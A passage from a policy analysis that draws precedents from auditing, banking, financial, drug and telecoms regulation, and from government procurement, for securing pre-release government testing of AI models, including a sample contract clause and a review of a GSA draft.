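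In May 2013, the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's finance ministry (PCAOB, 2013). Each side promised "the fullest assistance permissible", according to Subject to Inquiry's *The PCAOB and Chinese Regulators Reach Enforcement Cooperation Agreement* (2013). FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013) reported that the promise covered documents for investigations but did not extend to inspections. Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered Into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators* explains that the Chinese regulator could also refuse a request if it judged, case by case, that the documents contained "sensitive information". The PCAOB later added a note to its announcement, stating that Chinese cooperation since 2013 had been insufficient for timely access to documents and testimony.

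Penalising the auditors did not secure inspections either. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers, and they answered that Chinese law forbade them to comply. An administrative judge ordered a six-month suspension in 2014. The firms appealed, and in 2015 they settled for $500,000 each. The Chinese government still refused to allow the inspections, and the firms could not overrule it.

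Congress then put pressure on the companies that used those auditors. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating completely. After three consecutive years of such findings, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB (2021) made its first findings, against mainland China and Hong Kong, in December 2021.

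In August 2022 the two sides signed a new protocol. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the protocol gave the board sole discretion over which firms and audits to examine, a way to see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and direct access to everyone involved in an audit. The Chinese regulator described the deal more cautiously, saying that the Americans would get papers through the Chinese side and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews.

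The PCAOB tested the promise before relying on it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, deliberately including types of audit that China had previously closed to them, such as those of large state-owned companies. They added one audit because of information they received on the first day of fieldwork. They also set two deadlines for handing over documents, both of which the Chinese authorities met. In December the board withdrew its 2021 findings. This reset the count for more than 200 companies, by the estimate in Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022).

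The access had practical value. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, and that November it announced $7.9 million in penalties in its first settlements with firms from mainland China and Hong Kong.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, credited the ban, saying the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB, 2022). She had an interest in praising a statute her agency administers, but the timing supports her. The board had asked the same Chinese authorities for access for more than a decade and got little until a penalty existed. The Act alone changed nothing in its first year. The PCAOB's findings in December 2021 started the count toward a ban, and in March 2022 the SEC began naming the companies it applied to, while Chinese shares in New York fell sharply. In April China's regulator began facilitating document requests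 and proposed dropping a rule that inspections should rely mainly on Chinese officials. Access had therefore begun to improve four months before the parties signed the protocol, which suggests that the approaching penalty mattered more than the wording of the agreement.

China's economy was also weak at the time, and its government wanted to reassure foreign investors. In August 2022, five big state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, which reduced the number of sensitive audits that Beijing would have to open in future. These facts may explain why China gave way in 2022 and on what terms. But it probably would not have given way without the ban, since it had tolerated the dispute for years with almost no harm to itself.

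Congress has kept the threat in place, and at the end of December 2022 it shortened the period before the threat takes effect from three years to two. In October 2026 the board's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai as Washington increased its scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

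This is the nearest precedent for the dispute over Mythos 5.1, if the White House's reported request did cause Anthropic to withhold the model. In both cases, the company holding the material answered first to a host state that objected to sharing it. Fining the company does little to overcome such an objection. Overcoming it may require a penalty that the host state itself wants to avoid. The United States had such a penalty to use against China because Chinese companies wanted American investors.

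With AI, the United States is the host state, which makes the precedent much less encouraging for Britain. Losing the British market would cost a lab some revenue, but the US government might not mind, and British businesses would lose the model. The EU has a larger market, so its threat is stronger. Delay also matters more with AI. Inspectors can still review an audit file after two or three years, but the chance to test a model before release ends at launch. A law could bar a lab's products after it refused access for a second or third launch, but this would not protect anyone from the models released in the meantime.

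### Memoranda between banks and their supervisors

American bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) also sign memoranda of understanding, and these are no more enforceable than the ones between labs and AI evaluators. When examiners find weaknesses at a bank that is otherwise fairly sound, its supervisor may ask the board of directors to sign a list of what the bank will fix and by when. Supervisors usually keep the document confidential. They mostly use it for banks rated 3 on a scale where 5 is the worst, and take formal action against banks rated 4 or 5. A bank that breaks its memorandum faces no fine for the breach itself, and the supervisor cannot ask a court to enforce the document.

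Banks still have a strong reason to comply, because section 1818 of title 12 of the US Code gives supervisors much stronger instruments to use if a bank does not.

| Instrument | How the supervisor gets it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank's board signs it | No direct penalty; the supervisor can turn to a formal instrument |
| Formal written agreement | The bank signs it | A cease-and-desist order or daily fines for the breach itself |
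| Cease-and-desist order | The bank consents, or the supervisor wins after a hearing | Daily fines and a federal court order to comply |

To get an order against an unwilling bank, the supervisor serves a notice of charges, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. The supervisor must show an unsafe or unsound practice, or a violation of a law, of a written condition attached to an approval, or of a formal written agreement. Supervisors do not treat a memorandum as a formal written agreement, so breaking one is not enough to justify an order, and the supervisor must prove the underlying problem. A signed memorandum is still useful evidence that the directors knew about that problem. Most banks consent to an order, but a bank that contests one can appeal to a federal court, and the contested order takes effect 30 days after the supervisor serves it.

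The maximum fine for breaking an order ranges from $5,000 a day to $1 million a day for the most serious knowing violations, before adjustment for inflation. The supervisor can also ban directors and managers from the industry. As a last resort, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can end the bank's deposit insurance, and few banks could survive without it.

Section 1818 also lets a supervisor that has served a notice of charges issue a temporary order in an emergency. The order binds the bank immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. The usual ground is that the bank's conduct is likely to make it insolvent or harm depositors before the case ends. Another ground is that the bank's books and records are so incomplete or inaccurate that the supervisor cannot determine its financial condition through normal supervision. The supervisor can then order the bank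 to stop the activity that caused the problem and restore its records, without first proving that the bank is unsound. An AI statute could adopt almost the same rule and allow a temporary order against release solely because a developer's refusal to give access left the evaluator unable to assess the model.

A supervisor still has to use its powers in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, published in April 2023, found that staff had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum about the bank's weak risk management. The bank failed in March 2023, before they delivered it.

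Bank supervisors' use of memoranda supports the case for informal AI agreements, provided both sides know what will happen if an agreement fails. However, a bank's memorandum covers less than a lab's. Federal law already requires supervisors to examine banks, generally on site every 12 to 18 months, and a bank cannot refuse. The memorandum commits the bank to fixing problems that examiners have found. CAISI's agreements provide the access itself, and CAISI has no formal instrument to use if a lab withdraws it. Bank memoranda are therefore good evidence that an MoU can work when backed by statute, but they hardly show that one can work alone.

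### Undertakings that bind once accepted

Section 55L of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a financial firm turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A firm that holds a permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can ask the regulator to impose a requirement on it, for example that it take no new customers until it has repaired its controls. Lawyers call this a voluntary requirement. Once the FCA agrees, the requirement binds the firm just as if the FCA had imposed it on its own initiative. To change or cancel it, the firm must apply to the FCA, which may refuse if refusing would advance its objectives, such as protecting consumers.

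Firms apply largely because the same section lets the FCA impose a requirement on its own initiative. It can do so when a firm is failing, or likely to fail, to meet the minimum conditions for its permission, or when it considers the requirement desirable for advancing its objectives. A firm that applies first can negotiate the wording and avoid a public dispute. The FCA gets the requirement in place without having to defend it before the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to its decisions.

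A requirement can oblige a firm to do something or to stop doing it, and it can cover activities that would not normally need the FCA's permission. If the firm breaks it, the FCA can censure the firm publicly, impose a fine with no statutory maximum, seek an injunction, or restrict or cancel the firm's permission.

Such a duty is legally binding, but a firm can break it for years before being penalised. In September 2021 Starling Bank agreed to a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls against financial crime. Over the next two years it opened more than 54,000 accounts for about 49,000 such customers. The FCA fined it £29 million for this and for weak screening against sanctions lists, but not until October 2024, three years after Starling had agreed to the requirement.

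A breach by a lab might be easier to spot than Starling's, which was discovered only when somebody checked individual accounts against the restriction. If a lab undertook to give an evaluator 20 working days with a model before launching it, the evaluator would know on launch day whether the lab had complied, because the launch would be public. The evaluator would be less likely to notice internal use or a quiet release to a few customers, so the undertaking would have to cover both and require the lab to report them.

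AISI could not use section 55L, because it applies only to firms that need permission to offer financial services. Britain would need a new Act to give AISI a similar power, though not necessarily a licensing regime for AI. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority can accept undertakings from merging companies, and a court can enforce those undertakings even though the companies hold no licence from the Authority. The EU AI Act similarly allows a lab to offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

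The incentive to volunteer is harder to reproduce. A financial firm applies under section 55L because the FCA could impose the restriction anyway, and merging companies offer undertakings to avoid a longer investigation. A lab facing no such prospect would probably offer only what it already planned to do. Such an undertaking would still be useful if the statute let the regulator refuse to release the lab from it, because the lab would remain bound even if it later became reluctant.

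## What voluntary commitments achieved in medicines and telecoms

Regulators of medicines and telecoms have run voluntary and compulsory arrangements side by side, so the two can be compared. American drug companies are often late with studies that the law requires. Two companies that left a voluntary pricing scheme in Britain came under a compulsory one and paid about as much as before. In telecoms, an American regulator made a letter of promises a condition of a licence, then later revoked the licence. A British arrangement gave officials years of access to a Chinese company's code but little power to act on what they found.

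### Drug studies after approval

Some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug and asks for further studies. A study that the company agrees to in writing but is not legally required to do is called a postmarketing commitment, while one required by statute or regulation is called a postmarketing requirement. Until 2007, the FDA could require such studies only in a few situations, such as when it had approved a drug early, based on preliminary evidence. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of that year let it require a study of any serious safety risk, including one that emerged after approval.

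A company that misses a date in the timetable for one of these safety studies breaks the law unless it can show good cause. Before adjustment for inflation, the fine is up to $250,000 per violation, rising to as much as $10 million in a single proceeding if the company persists after a written warning. FDA can also treat the drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship.

FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the position at the end of September 2024.

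| | Required studies | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Open studies | 1,636 | 386 |
| Share of open studies off schedule | 30% | 20% |
| Studies set in the 2018 fiscal year | 316 | 100 |
| Of those, fulfilled by September 2024 | 35% | 69% |
| Of those, delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Of those, released by FDA from the obligation | 20% | 13% |

On these figures, companies kept their voluntary commitments better than their legal duties, but the two groups contain different studies. The Pink Sheet's *Throwing The Postmarketing Switch* (2011) reports that after the 2007 Act, safety studies imposed by FDA made up a growing share of companies' work after approval, while commitments declined. If FDA required the studies that companies least wanted to run, or that took longest, those studies would probably have finished later whether or not they were required. FDA also generally measures delay against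 the original timetable, even after accepting that a company needs more time.

Comparison with the years before 2007 is no easier. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that the agency initially classed 63 per cent of the studies open when the Act passed as pending, meaning not yet started, and only 7 per cent as delayed. A study stays pending until its planned start date has passed, so a commitment without a start date could never be classed as delayed. The Act required FDA to review its backlog of safety commitments and give them start and completion dates. Some of the delays on record today may therefore be there only because the commitments now have dates.

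Penalties differ by type of required study, which allows a rough test of whether they matter. FDA's counts imply that about 41 per cent of open paediatric studies were off schedule in 2024, when the law exempted companies from fines for missing them and did not let FDA withdraw a drug for that reason. The figure was about 25 per cent for safety studies under the 2007 Act, for which companies can be fined. It was about 17 per cent for studies meant to confirm the benefit of drugs approved early, where FDA can withdraw the approval if the company does not pursue the study diligently.

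The evidence does not establish that compulsion raised completion rates. The order of those rates is what one would expect if stronger penalties improved compliance, but researchers also find it hard to recruit children for trials, and voluntary commitments did nearly as well as the confirmatory studies without any penalty. The 2007 Act clearly let FDA require a safety study from a company that would not have agreed to one.

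Legal duties also need enforcement. The law requires companies to file annual progress reports, but they failed to file 101 of the 750 due in the 2024 fiscal year. In the report that gives these figures, FDA cites its enforcement powers but records no use of them. A $10 million fine is a small cost for a drug that earns billions, and taking the drug off the market would harm patients who rely on it.

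FDA has less leverage after approval because the company can already sell the drug. Congress tried to correct this in December 2022 by letting FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval is granted. A government evaluator with the power to delay an AI model's release would lose leverage in the same way if it let the lab release the model in return for a promise of later testing.

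### When refusing an inspection makes a drug illegal to sell

Refusing to let FDA inspectors into a drug factory was already illegal before 2012. That year, Congress made a drug count as adulterated if the owner or operator of the place that made or stored it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection", or refuses entry. Federal law bans shipping adulterated drugs between states, and FDA can stop them at the border. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

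FDA does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug. An inspector who cannot get into a factory cannot prove that it is dirty, and before 2012 a company with something to hide might have preferred being penalized for refusing an inspection to being inspected. Under the 2012 rule, refusing puts the company's right to sell its product at risk. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* describes the choice as giving FDA access or losing permission to market the product.

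Outright refusal is easy to recognise, but a company can also obstruct an inspection while appearing to cooperate. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) sets out conduct that may count as obstruction:

- The company will not agree to a start date, or asks for a later one, without a reasonable explanation.
- Staff leave the inspector in a conference room, without documents or the people responsible, long enough to interfere with the inspection.
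- The company closes off a working area of the factory until some future date.
- It fails to produce records within the time FDA has set.

The last example also covers records that FDA requests before an inspection or instead of one. The law firm King & Spalding noted that for several years FDA had been citing companies for delays in handing over documents.

FDA accepts reasonable explanations. For example, a factory that makes a drug once a month can ask for a date when production is running. A company can take longer to translate records or compile a very large number of them, and it can require inspectors to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. The guidance is not binding, so a company can dispute FDA's view of what is reasonable, but both sides start from the same examples.

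Most of these tactics have close equivalents in AI testing. A lab could agree to a test and then supply a connection that keeps failing, send the wrong version of the model, or offer a test date after the launch. A rule against "refusal" alone would not cover any of these. A rule modelled on the FDA's would make either refusal or unreasonable delay grounds for stopping the release.

The rule still depends on FDA's willingness to use it. FDA can act more easily against a foreign factory because it can detain the factory's goods at the border. If an American company keeps shipping, FDA may have to ask a court to seize the drugs or order the company to stop. FDA has also let some foreign factories under import bans keep sending particular medicines that were in short supply. Governments could face the same difficulty with an AI model if hospitals or the armed forces depended on it, although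 an unreleased model has no users who would lose access.

### Two companies leave Britain's pricing scheme

Britain has controlled its spending on branded medicines partly by agreement with the industry. For the scheme that ran from 2019 to 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) agreed that the health service's bill for branded medicines could grow by 2 per cent a year. When sales went over that cap, the companies in the scheme paid back the excess through a levy on their sales (Department of Health and Social Care, *Voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing and access VPAS media fact sheet*, 2023).

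A company that declined to join the voluntary scheme (VPAS), or left it, fell automatically under the Branded Health Service Medicines (Costs) Regulations 2018 (Taylor Wessing, *Eli Lilly and AbbVie pull out of VPAS*, 2023). Voluntary AI testing in the United States and Britain has no such statutory backstop.

The arrangement came under strain when health service spending on medicines rose faster than the cap. The voluntary levy rose from 15 per cent of sales in 2022 to 26.5 per cent in 2023. On 16 January 2023 the ABPI announced that AbbVie and Eli Lilly, two of the world's largest drug companies, had left. The statutory rate was then 24.4 per cent, but The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two major drug manufacturers pull out of voluntary repayment arrangements* (2023) reported that the government was already consulting on raising it to 27.5 per cent from April. The government did raise it, and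 The Pharmaceutical Journal's *'A global outlier'* later reported that the two companies were paying the higher rate.

Leaving the voluntary scheme made almost no difference to the levy. A company with £100 million of sales spread evenly over 2023 would have paid £26.5 million under the voluntary scheme and about £26.7 million under the statutory scheme, which charged 24.4 per cent for three months and 27.5 per cent for nine.

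The companies' motives were therefore probably not simply financial. ABPI's *Leading global pharma firms exit UK drug pricing agreement* called their departure a warning signal to the government and a protest against rising repayments. The association also said that companies found the voluntary scheme hard to defend to their global boards, and that a charge imposed by law was "easier to justify". A lab's managers might likewise find testing easier to defend to shareholders if the law required it.

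The backstop preserved the payments and gave the government time. The government did not have to sue the companies, negotiate with them, or pass a new law when they left. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Proposed update to the statutory scheme* (2024), the voluntary scheme ran to its planned end and a new voluntary agreement replaced it in January 2024, while the statutory scheme remained in place.

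The backstop did not preserve the companies' goodwill. The voluntary agreement also aimed to get new medicines to patients sooner and to support the industry in Britain. Regulations that set prices and payments cannot make a company want to help with either, nor could they oblige AbbVie or Lilly to build a factory in Britain or launch a new drug there. Money is also easier to compel than access to an AI model, because the government can calculate a levy from sales figures. A backstop for AI could probably secure access to the model and a minimum period of testing, but not the engineers' informal advice.

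In medicines, compliance was most durable where leaving or refusing automatically brought a consequence no better for the company than cooperating. The pricing regulations applied to AbbVie and Lilly as soon as they left the voluntary scheme. Under the inspection rule, refusal itself also triggers a consequence, though FDA may still have to enforce it. When a study is late, FDA must decide whether the company had good cause and then choose to punish it, and by that time patients are already taking the drug.

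### How a letter became a licence condition

Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a company needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. The FCC can attach conditions. When the company has a foreign owner, the FCC asks the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies whether the company poses a risk to national security.

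The agencies have often responded by negotiating a letter of assurances, in which the company promises, for example, to protect customers' records. On its own, such a letter resembles the memoranda that AI labs sign. The agencies then ask the FCC to make compliance a condition of the company's authorisation. If the FCC agrees, a company that breaks its promises also breaches the terms of its authorisation.

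China Telecom (Americas), the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, went through this process in 2007. The group had held its first international authorisation since 2001, but it needed the FCC's approval that year for an internal reorganisation, and the agencies used the occasion to obtain promises they had not secured at the start. The company signed its letter on 17 July, and on 9 August the agencies petitioned the FCC to make compliance with it a condition of approval. The FCC then approved the reorganisation on that condition.

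The company made five commitments, according to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021). It would make its American customers' records available in the United States when American authorities lawfully demanded them. It would take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to records and communications. It would not give either to a foreign government without American consent or a court order. It would keep a contact in the United States to deal with legal demands. It would also tell the agencies about material changes and about any action that required notice or an application to the FCC.

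If the company broke a promise in the letter, the agencies could ask the FCC to change or revoke its authorisations, but had no power to revoke them. A similar division of labour would suit AI testing, because a technical evaluator could negotiate the details of access and a regulator could enforce them. Labs might be less willing to talk to the evaluator if it were also a regulator.

### The revocation of China Telecom's authorisations

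In 2016 the company told the government that it had at times stored American records abroad in 2013 and 2014 without the advance notice it had promised. The agencies asked for its cybersecurity policies in June 2018 and did not receive them until December. In April 2020 they recommended that the FCC revoke the company's authorisations. The Department of Justice said it had found the breaches through its programme for monitoring such agreements. In June 2020 a Senate subcommittee reported that the agencies had exercised minimal oversight of Chinese state-owned carriers, which may explain why the problems took so long to surface.

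The FCC ordered the company to explain itself, received its response, opened formal proceedings in December 2020 and took a second round of written arguments. In November 2021 it revoked the authorisations and gave the company 60 days to stop the services they covered. Its main reason was the risk that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. The FCC also found that the company had wilfully broken two of its five promises, which was a separate ground for ending the two international authorisations. Staff at foreign affiliates could still access American records through a shared database, and the company had not told the agencies about two applications to the FCC for codes used to route international calls.

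The company argued that the letter left it free to choose security measures that suited its network. The FCC replied that, despite several opportunities, the company had not shown what measures it had taken or when.

The company took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington and lost in December 2022. The court held in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Edwards, 2022) that the breach of the letter justified revocation independently of the security risk. The court deferred to the government's judgment of what "all practicable measures" required. It also held that the company had no right to a live hearing or to search the government's files for evidence. An exchange of written arguments was enough, largely because the company did not dispute the main facts.

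This outcome qualifies the objection that a lab can decide for itself what a promise of "appropriate" access requires. Once a similarly vague promise became a licence condition, the regulator could interpret it, and the court would not readily replace the regulator's reading with the company's. Precise terms were still useful. The duty to report FCC applications left little room for dispute, and the company admitted it had not reported two of them.

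The case is stronger evidence of the licence's power than of the letter's. The court held that the security risk alone would also have justified revocation, and the FCC soon revoked the authorisations of China Unicom (Americas), which had no security agreement with the agencies. A divided appeals court upheld that decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). The letter did make the government's task easier, because it is simpler to prove that a company failed to send two notices than to predict how a foreign government might use the company. Courts also defer heavily to the executive on national security, but an American lab disputing the length of a model test could expect closer judicial review than a company owned by the Chinese state.

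The FCC acted 19 months after the agencies recommended revocation and more than 14 years after the company signed the letter. Such a delay may be tolerable for a carrier that provides the same service for decades, but a lab could launch several generations of models in 19 months. A licence condition on AI testing would therefore need a much faster interim remedy.

### Testing Huawei's code in Banbury

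British telecoms operators had been installing equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, since the mid-2000s. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, whose staff looked for security flaws in Huawei's products on behalf of the government and operators.

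Having a company pay for its own examination creates a conflict of interest, so the government added safeguards. The centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. Its chair was the head of what became the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The NCSC approved the programme of tests, and outside auditors checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that these arrangements had worked robustly in 2020. That year the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, despite the pandemic.

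The centre's staff could examine Huawei's source code as well as the finished equipment, which is comparable to white-box access to an AI model. But they had trouble confirming that Huawei had built the software running in British networks from the source code they examined. Engineers call this the problem of binary equivalence, and AI evaluators face a version of it when a lab changes a model between testing and release. The board was still reporting progress on the problem in 2021, ten years after the centre opened.

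The oversight board's assessments became more critical over time. In its 2016 annual report, the board advised that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. For 2017–18 it could give only "limited assurance". In March 2019 it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019) and repeated that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks (Li and Soo, *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*).

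The following year's report disclosed a flaw of national significance, which Huawei had fixed before anyone exploited it. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* noted that the number of vulnerabilities had risen significantly since 2018, and that the NCSC blamed poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. This is good evidence that examiners paid by a company can criticise it severely if a government body directs their work. The board published its conclusions every year, so operators and Parliament could read them too.

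But the board could not make Huawei write better software. According to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*, the HCSEC Oversight Board said in its 2020 report that it had not yet seen anything to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its proposed programme to transform its engineering. The board also acknowledged in that report that it had no direct say in Huawei's wider corporate strategy. By 2021 Huawei had made sustained progress on particular faults, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality during the previous year. The board's formal role was to advise the National Security Adviser, and it could not order operators to remove equipment.

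The government restricted Huawei in July 2020, more because of new US export rules than because of the defects. The rules cut Huawei off from chip-making technology it relied on, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of assessing equipment built with substitutes. Ministers told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

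Huawei had less reason to help as its British business shrank. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that a "contractual matter", arising from uncertainty about forthcoming legislation, had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. The board insisted that the NCSC alone must choose and said that Huawei understood this. It did not publish the details, so it is hard to judge how serious the restriction was. But the restriction affected the government's right to decide what to test, one of the most important terms of the arrangement, and the board could only object.

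### What the 2021 Act added

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave the government the power it had lacked. It requires operators of public telecoms networks to identify and reduce security risks, including risks from their suppliers, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces these duties. It also lets a minister designate a supplier on national security grounds and direct operators to limit or stop using its equipment, or to remove it. An operator that disobeys a direction can be fined up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover, or up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach.

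Operators had been following a policy announcement until October 2022, when the government designated Huawei and issued directions to 35 operators. The directions made the 2027 deadline for 5G a legal duty and set further deadlines for other parts of the networks.

The main penalties in the Act fall on the operators, which the government can reach easily because their networks are in Britain. A fine on Huawei might have been hard to collect and might not have mattered much to a company already losing its British sales. Congress similarly opened Chinese auditors to inspection by threatening the companies that used them. An equivalent rule for AI would let businesses or public bodies in Britain use a model only if AISI had tested it, though they would lose the model if the lab refused testing.

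In both countries, the government's hold over the company depended on controlling something the company needed. Huawei cooperated with the centre in Banbury while British sales made it worthwhile, and cooperated less when the government began to close the market. China Telecom's promises stayed enforceable after the company stopped keeping some of them, because the FCC had made them conditions of an authorisation the company needed.

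## Access through government contracts

A government that buys AI models can make testing a term of the sale, and can enforce that term by withholding payment instead of going to court. The US government has drafted a testing clause for its AI contracts, but the clause covers models that agencies use and would not let anyone test a model before its public release. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Defense Department's new name for itself) also shows that a lab may risk losing a very large customer rather than accept a term it objects to.

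### Where a testing right can go

A government buyer can require access as early as the invitation to bid, by refusing to consider any model whose developer has not let a named evaluator test it by a set date. A developer that declines loses the chance of the sale, and the buyer does not have to go to court. However, EU procurement law requires contract conditions to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, and Britain's Procurement Act 2023 limits conditions of participation to proportionate checks that a bidder can do the job. A bidder could therefore challenge a demand to test models that the buyer does not plan to use.

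A buyer runs an acceptance test at delivery and owes nothing until the product passes. The US government's standard terms for commercial purchases reserve a right to inspect or test whatever the seller submits for acceptance. Because a lab can change a model after delivery, the buyer also needs the right to keep testing for as long as it uses the model, and to test each replacement before switching to it.

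Many agencies buy access to a lab's model from a cloud company, or from a software firm that has built the model into its own product, so the lab has promised the agency nothing. Flow-down clauses address this by requiring the main contractor to put the same duties into its contracts with suppliers. Even then, the agency can usually sue only the contractor, which may have little influence over a lab many times its size.

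If the seller breaks the testing term, the government can terminate for cause, refuse to pay for anything it has not accepted, and claim the extra cost of buying elsewhere. Withholding part of the fee is often a better threat, because the government loses the model if it terminates.

### A model clause

The sample clause below is meant to cover unreleased models. The "Developer" is the lab, and the "Supplier" is whoever sells to the government. The two may be the same company.

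1. This clause applies to every model supplied under this contract, and to every more capable general-purpose model that the Developer plans to release during its term.
2. At least 20 working days before anyone outside the Developer first uses such a model, the Developer shall give the Evaluator the version it intends to release and a version without refusal training or filters, with the access described in the Schedule.
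3. Late, partial or unreliable access is a refusal, unless the Evaluator agrees in writing that the Developer could not have prevented it.
4. After a refusal the Buyer may at once withhold 20 per cent of all fees until access is complete. If access is not complete within ten working days, the Buyer may terminate for cause.
5. The Supplier shall obtain the Developer's signature to this clause, as a promise made directly to the Buyer, before the contract begins.
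6. Notice to end this contract takes effect 60 working days after the other party receives it.

The first paragraph is the most valuable and the most open to challenge, since it covers models the government may never buy. The buyer could defend it by showing that it expects to switch to each new model as the lab retires the old one. Because the lab signs directly, the buyer can sue the lab as well as the contractor. The notice period serves the same purpose as the 45 days the SEC required of investment banks.

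Nothing in the clause stops the launch. A lab willing to lose the fees could release the model on the day it had planned.

### The American draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies, has been drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft it circulated in March, would let agencies run automated tests, including safety tests, at any time with their own benchmarks, and would require the contractor to supply the tools and interfaces. The government could keep its benchmarks secret. The draft also classes them as government data, which contractors may not use for training, so a lab could not lawfully train a model to pass them.

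The tests would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so an agency would be testing a model it already had, in the form it already used. The draft bars a system from refusing government requests because of the contractor's discretionary policies. This rule might remove some filters, but the draft does not require retraining, so refusals that the lab has trained into the model would remain. Agencies would therefore not get a helpful-only version to test.

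The draft comes closest to advance access in its terms on successor models. Before withdrawing a model, a contractor would have to use "reasonable effort" to let the government try the new one alongside it, for at least 30 calendar days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, roughly what the EU Code treats as appropriate. But the period is counted back from the date the old model is replaced, regardless of when the new one launches publicly. A lab could sell the new model to everyone else for months and still comply, provided it kept the old one running for the government in the meantime.

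GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) describes the draft as a way to gather feedback before deciding on further action, so it was not yet binding. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, compares the two versions. The revision keeps the secret benchmarks and the trial period for successors. It applies only where a language model processes government data, and it exempts models inside common products such as word processors. It also adds four flow-down clauses, including one for the developer of the underlying model. A contractor could instead collect signed assurances from its suppliers. It would have 72 hours to report any breach it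 knew of.

The consequences of a breach are milder in the revision. An agency could still suspend a system that performed badly, but the contractor would pay for removing it only if the contractor had received specific written notice of a problem and failed to fix it, and only up to a cap. That liability covers breaches of the draft's "Unbiased AI Principles", which concern truthfulness and political neutrality, so a model that failed a test of whether it would help with weapons would not trigger it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or trade secrets. A lab could cite this to refuse any request for white-box access.

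Suppliers still objected. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC (2026)). Such a developer may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain through which the duties could be passed on. BSA, the software industry's association, warned that the clause would limit the government's access to cutting-edge AI. Both groups want lighter terms, but the warning is believable because a company that dislikes a contract can decline to sell to the government.

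### What CAISI's agreement with GSA adds

GSA writes the contracts but has less experience testing models than CAISI. On 18 March 2026 the two signed a memorandum of understanding covering USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI would help develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in agencies' real work, and the partnership would produce guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments".

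Deployment here means use by an agency. GSA says the purpose is to test systems "before agencies use them in real-world settings", which may be long after the public started using them. Both signatories are government bodies, so the memorandum gives CAISI no rights over any lab. It is useful because it combines CAISI's evaluation methods with GSA's contractual rights as a buyer, much as American security agencies negotiated China Telecom's promises and left the FCC to enforce them.

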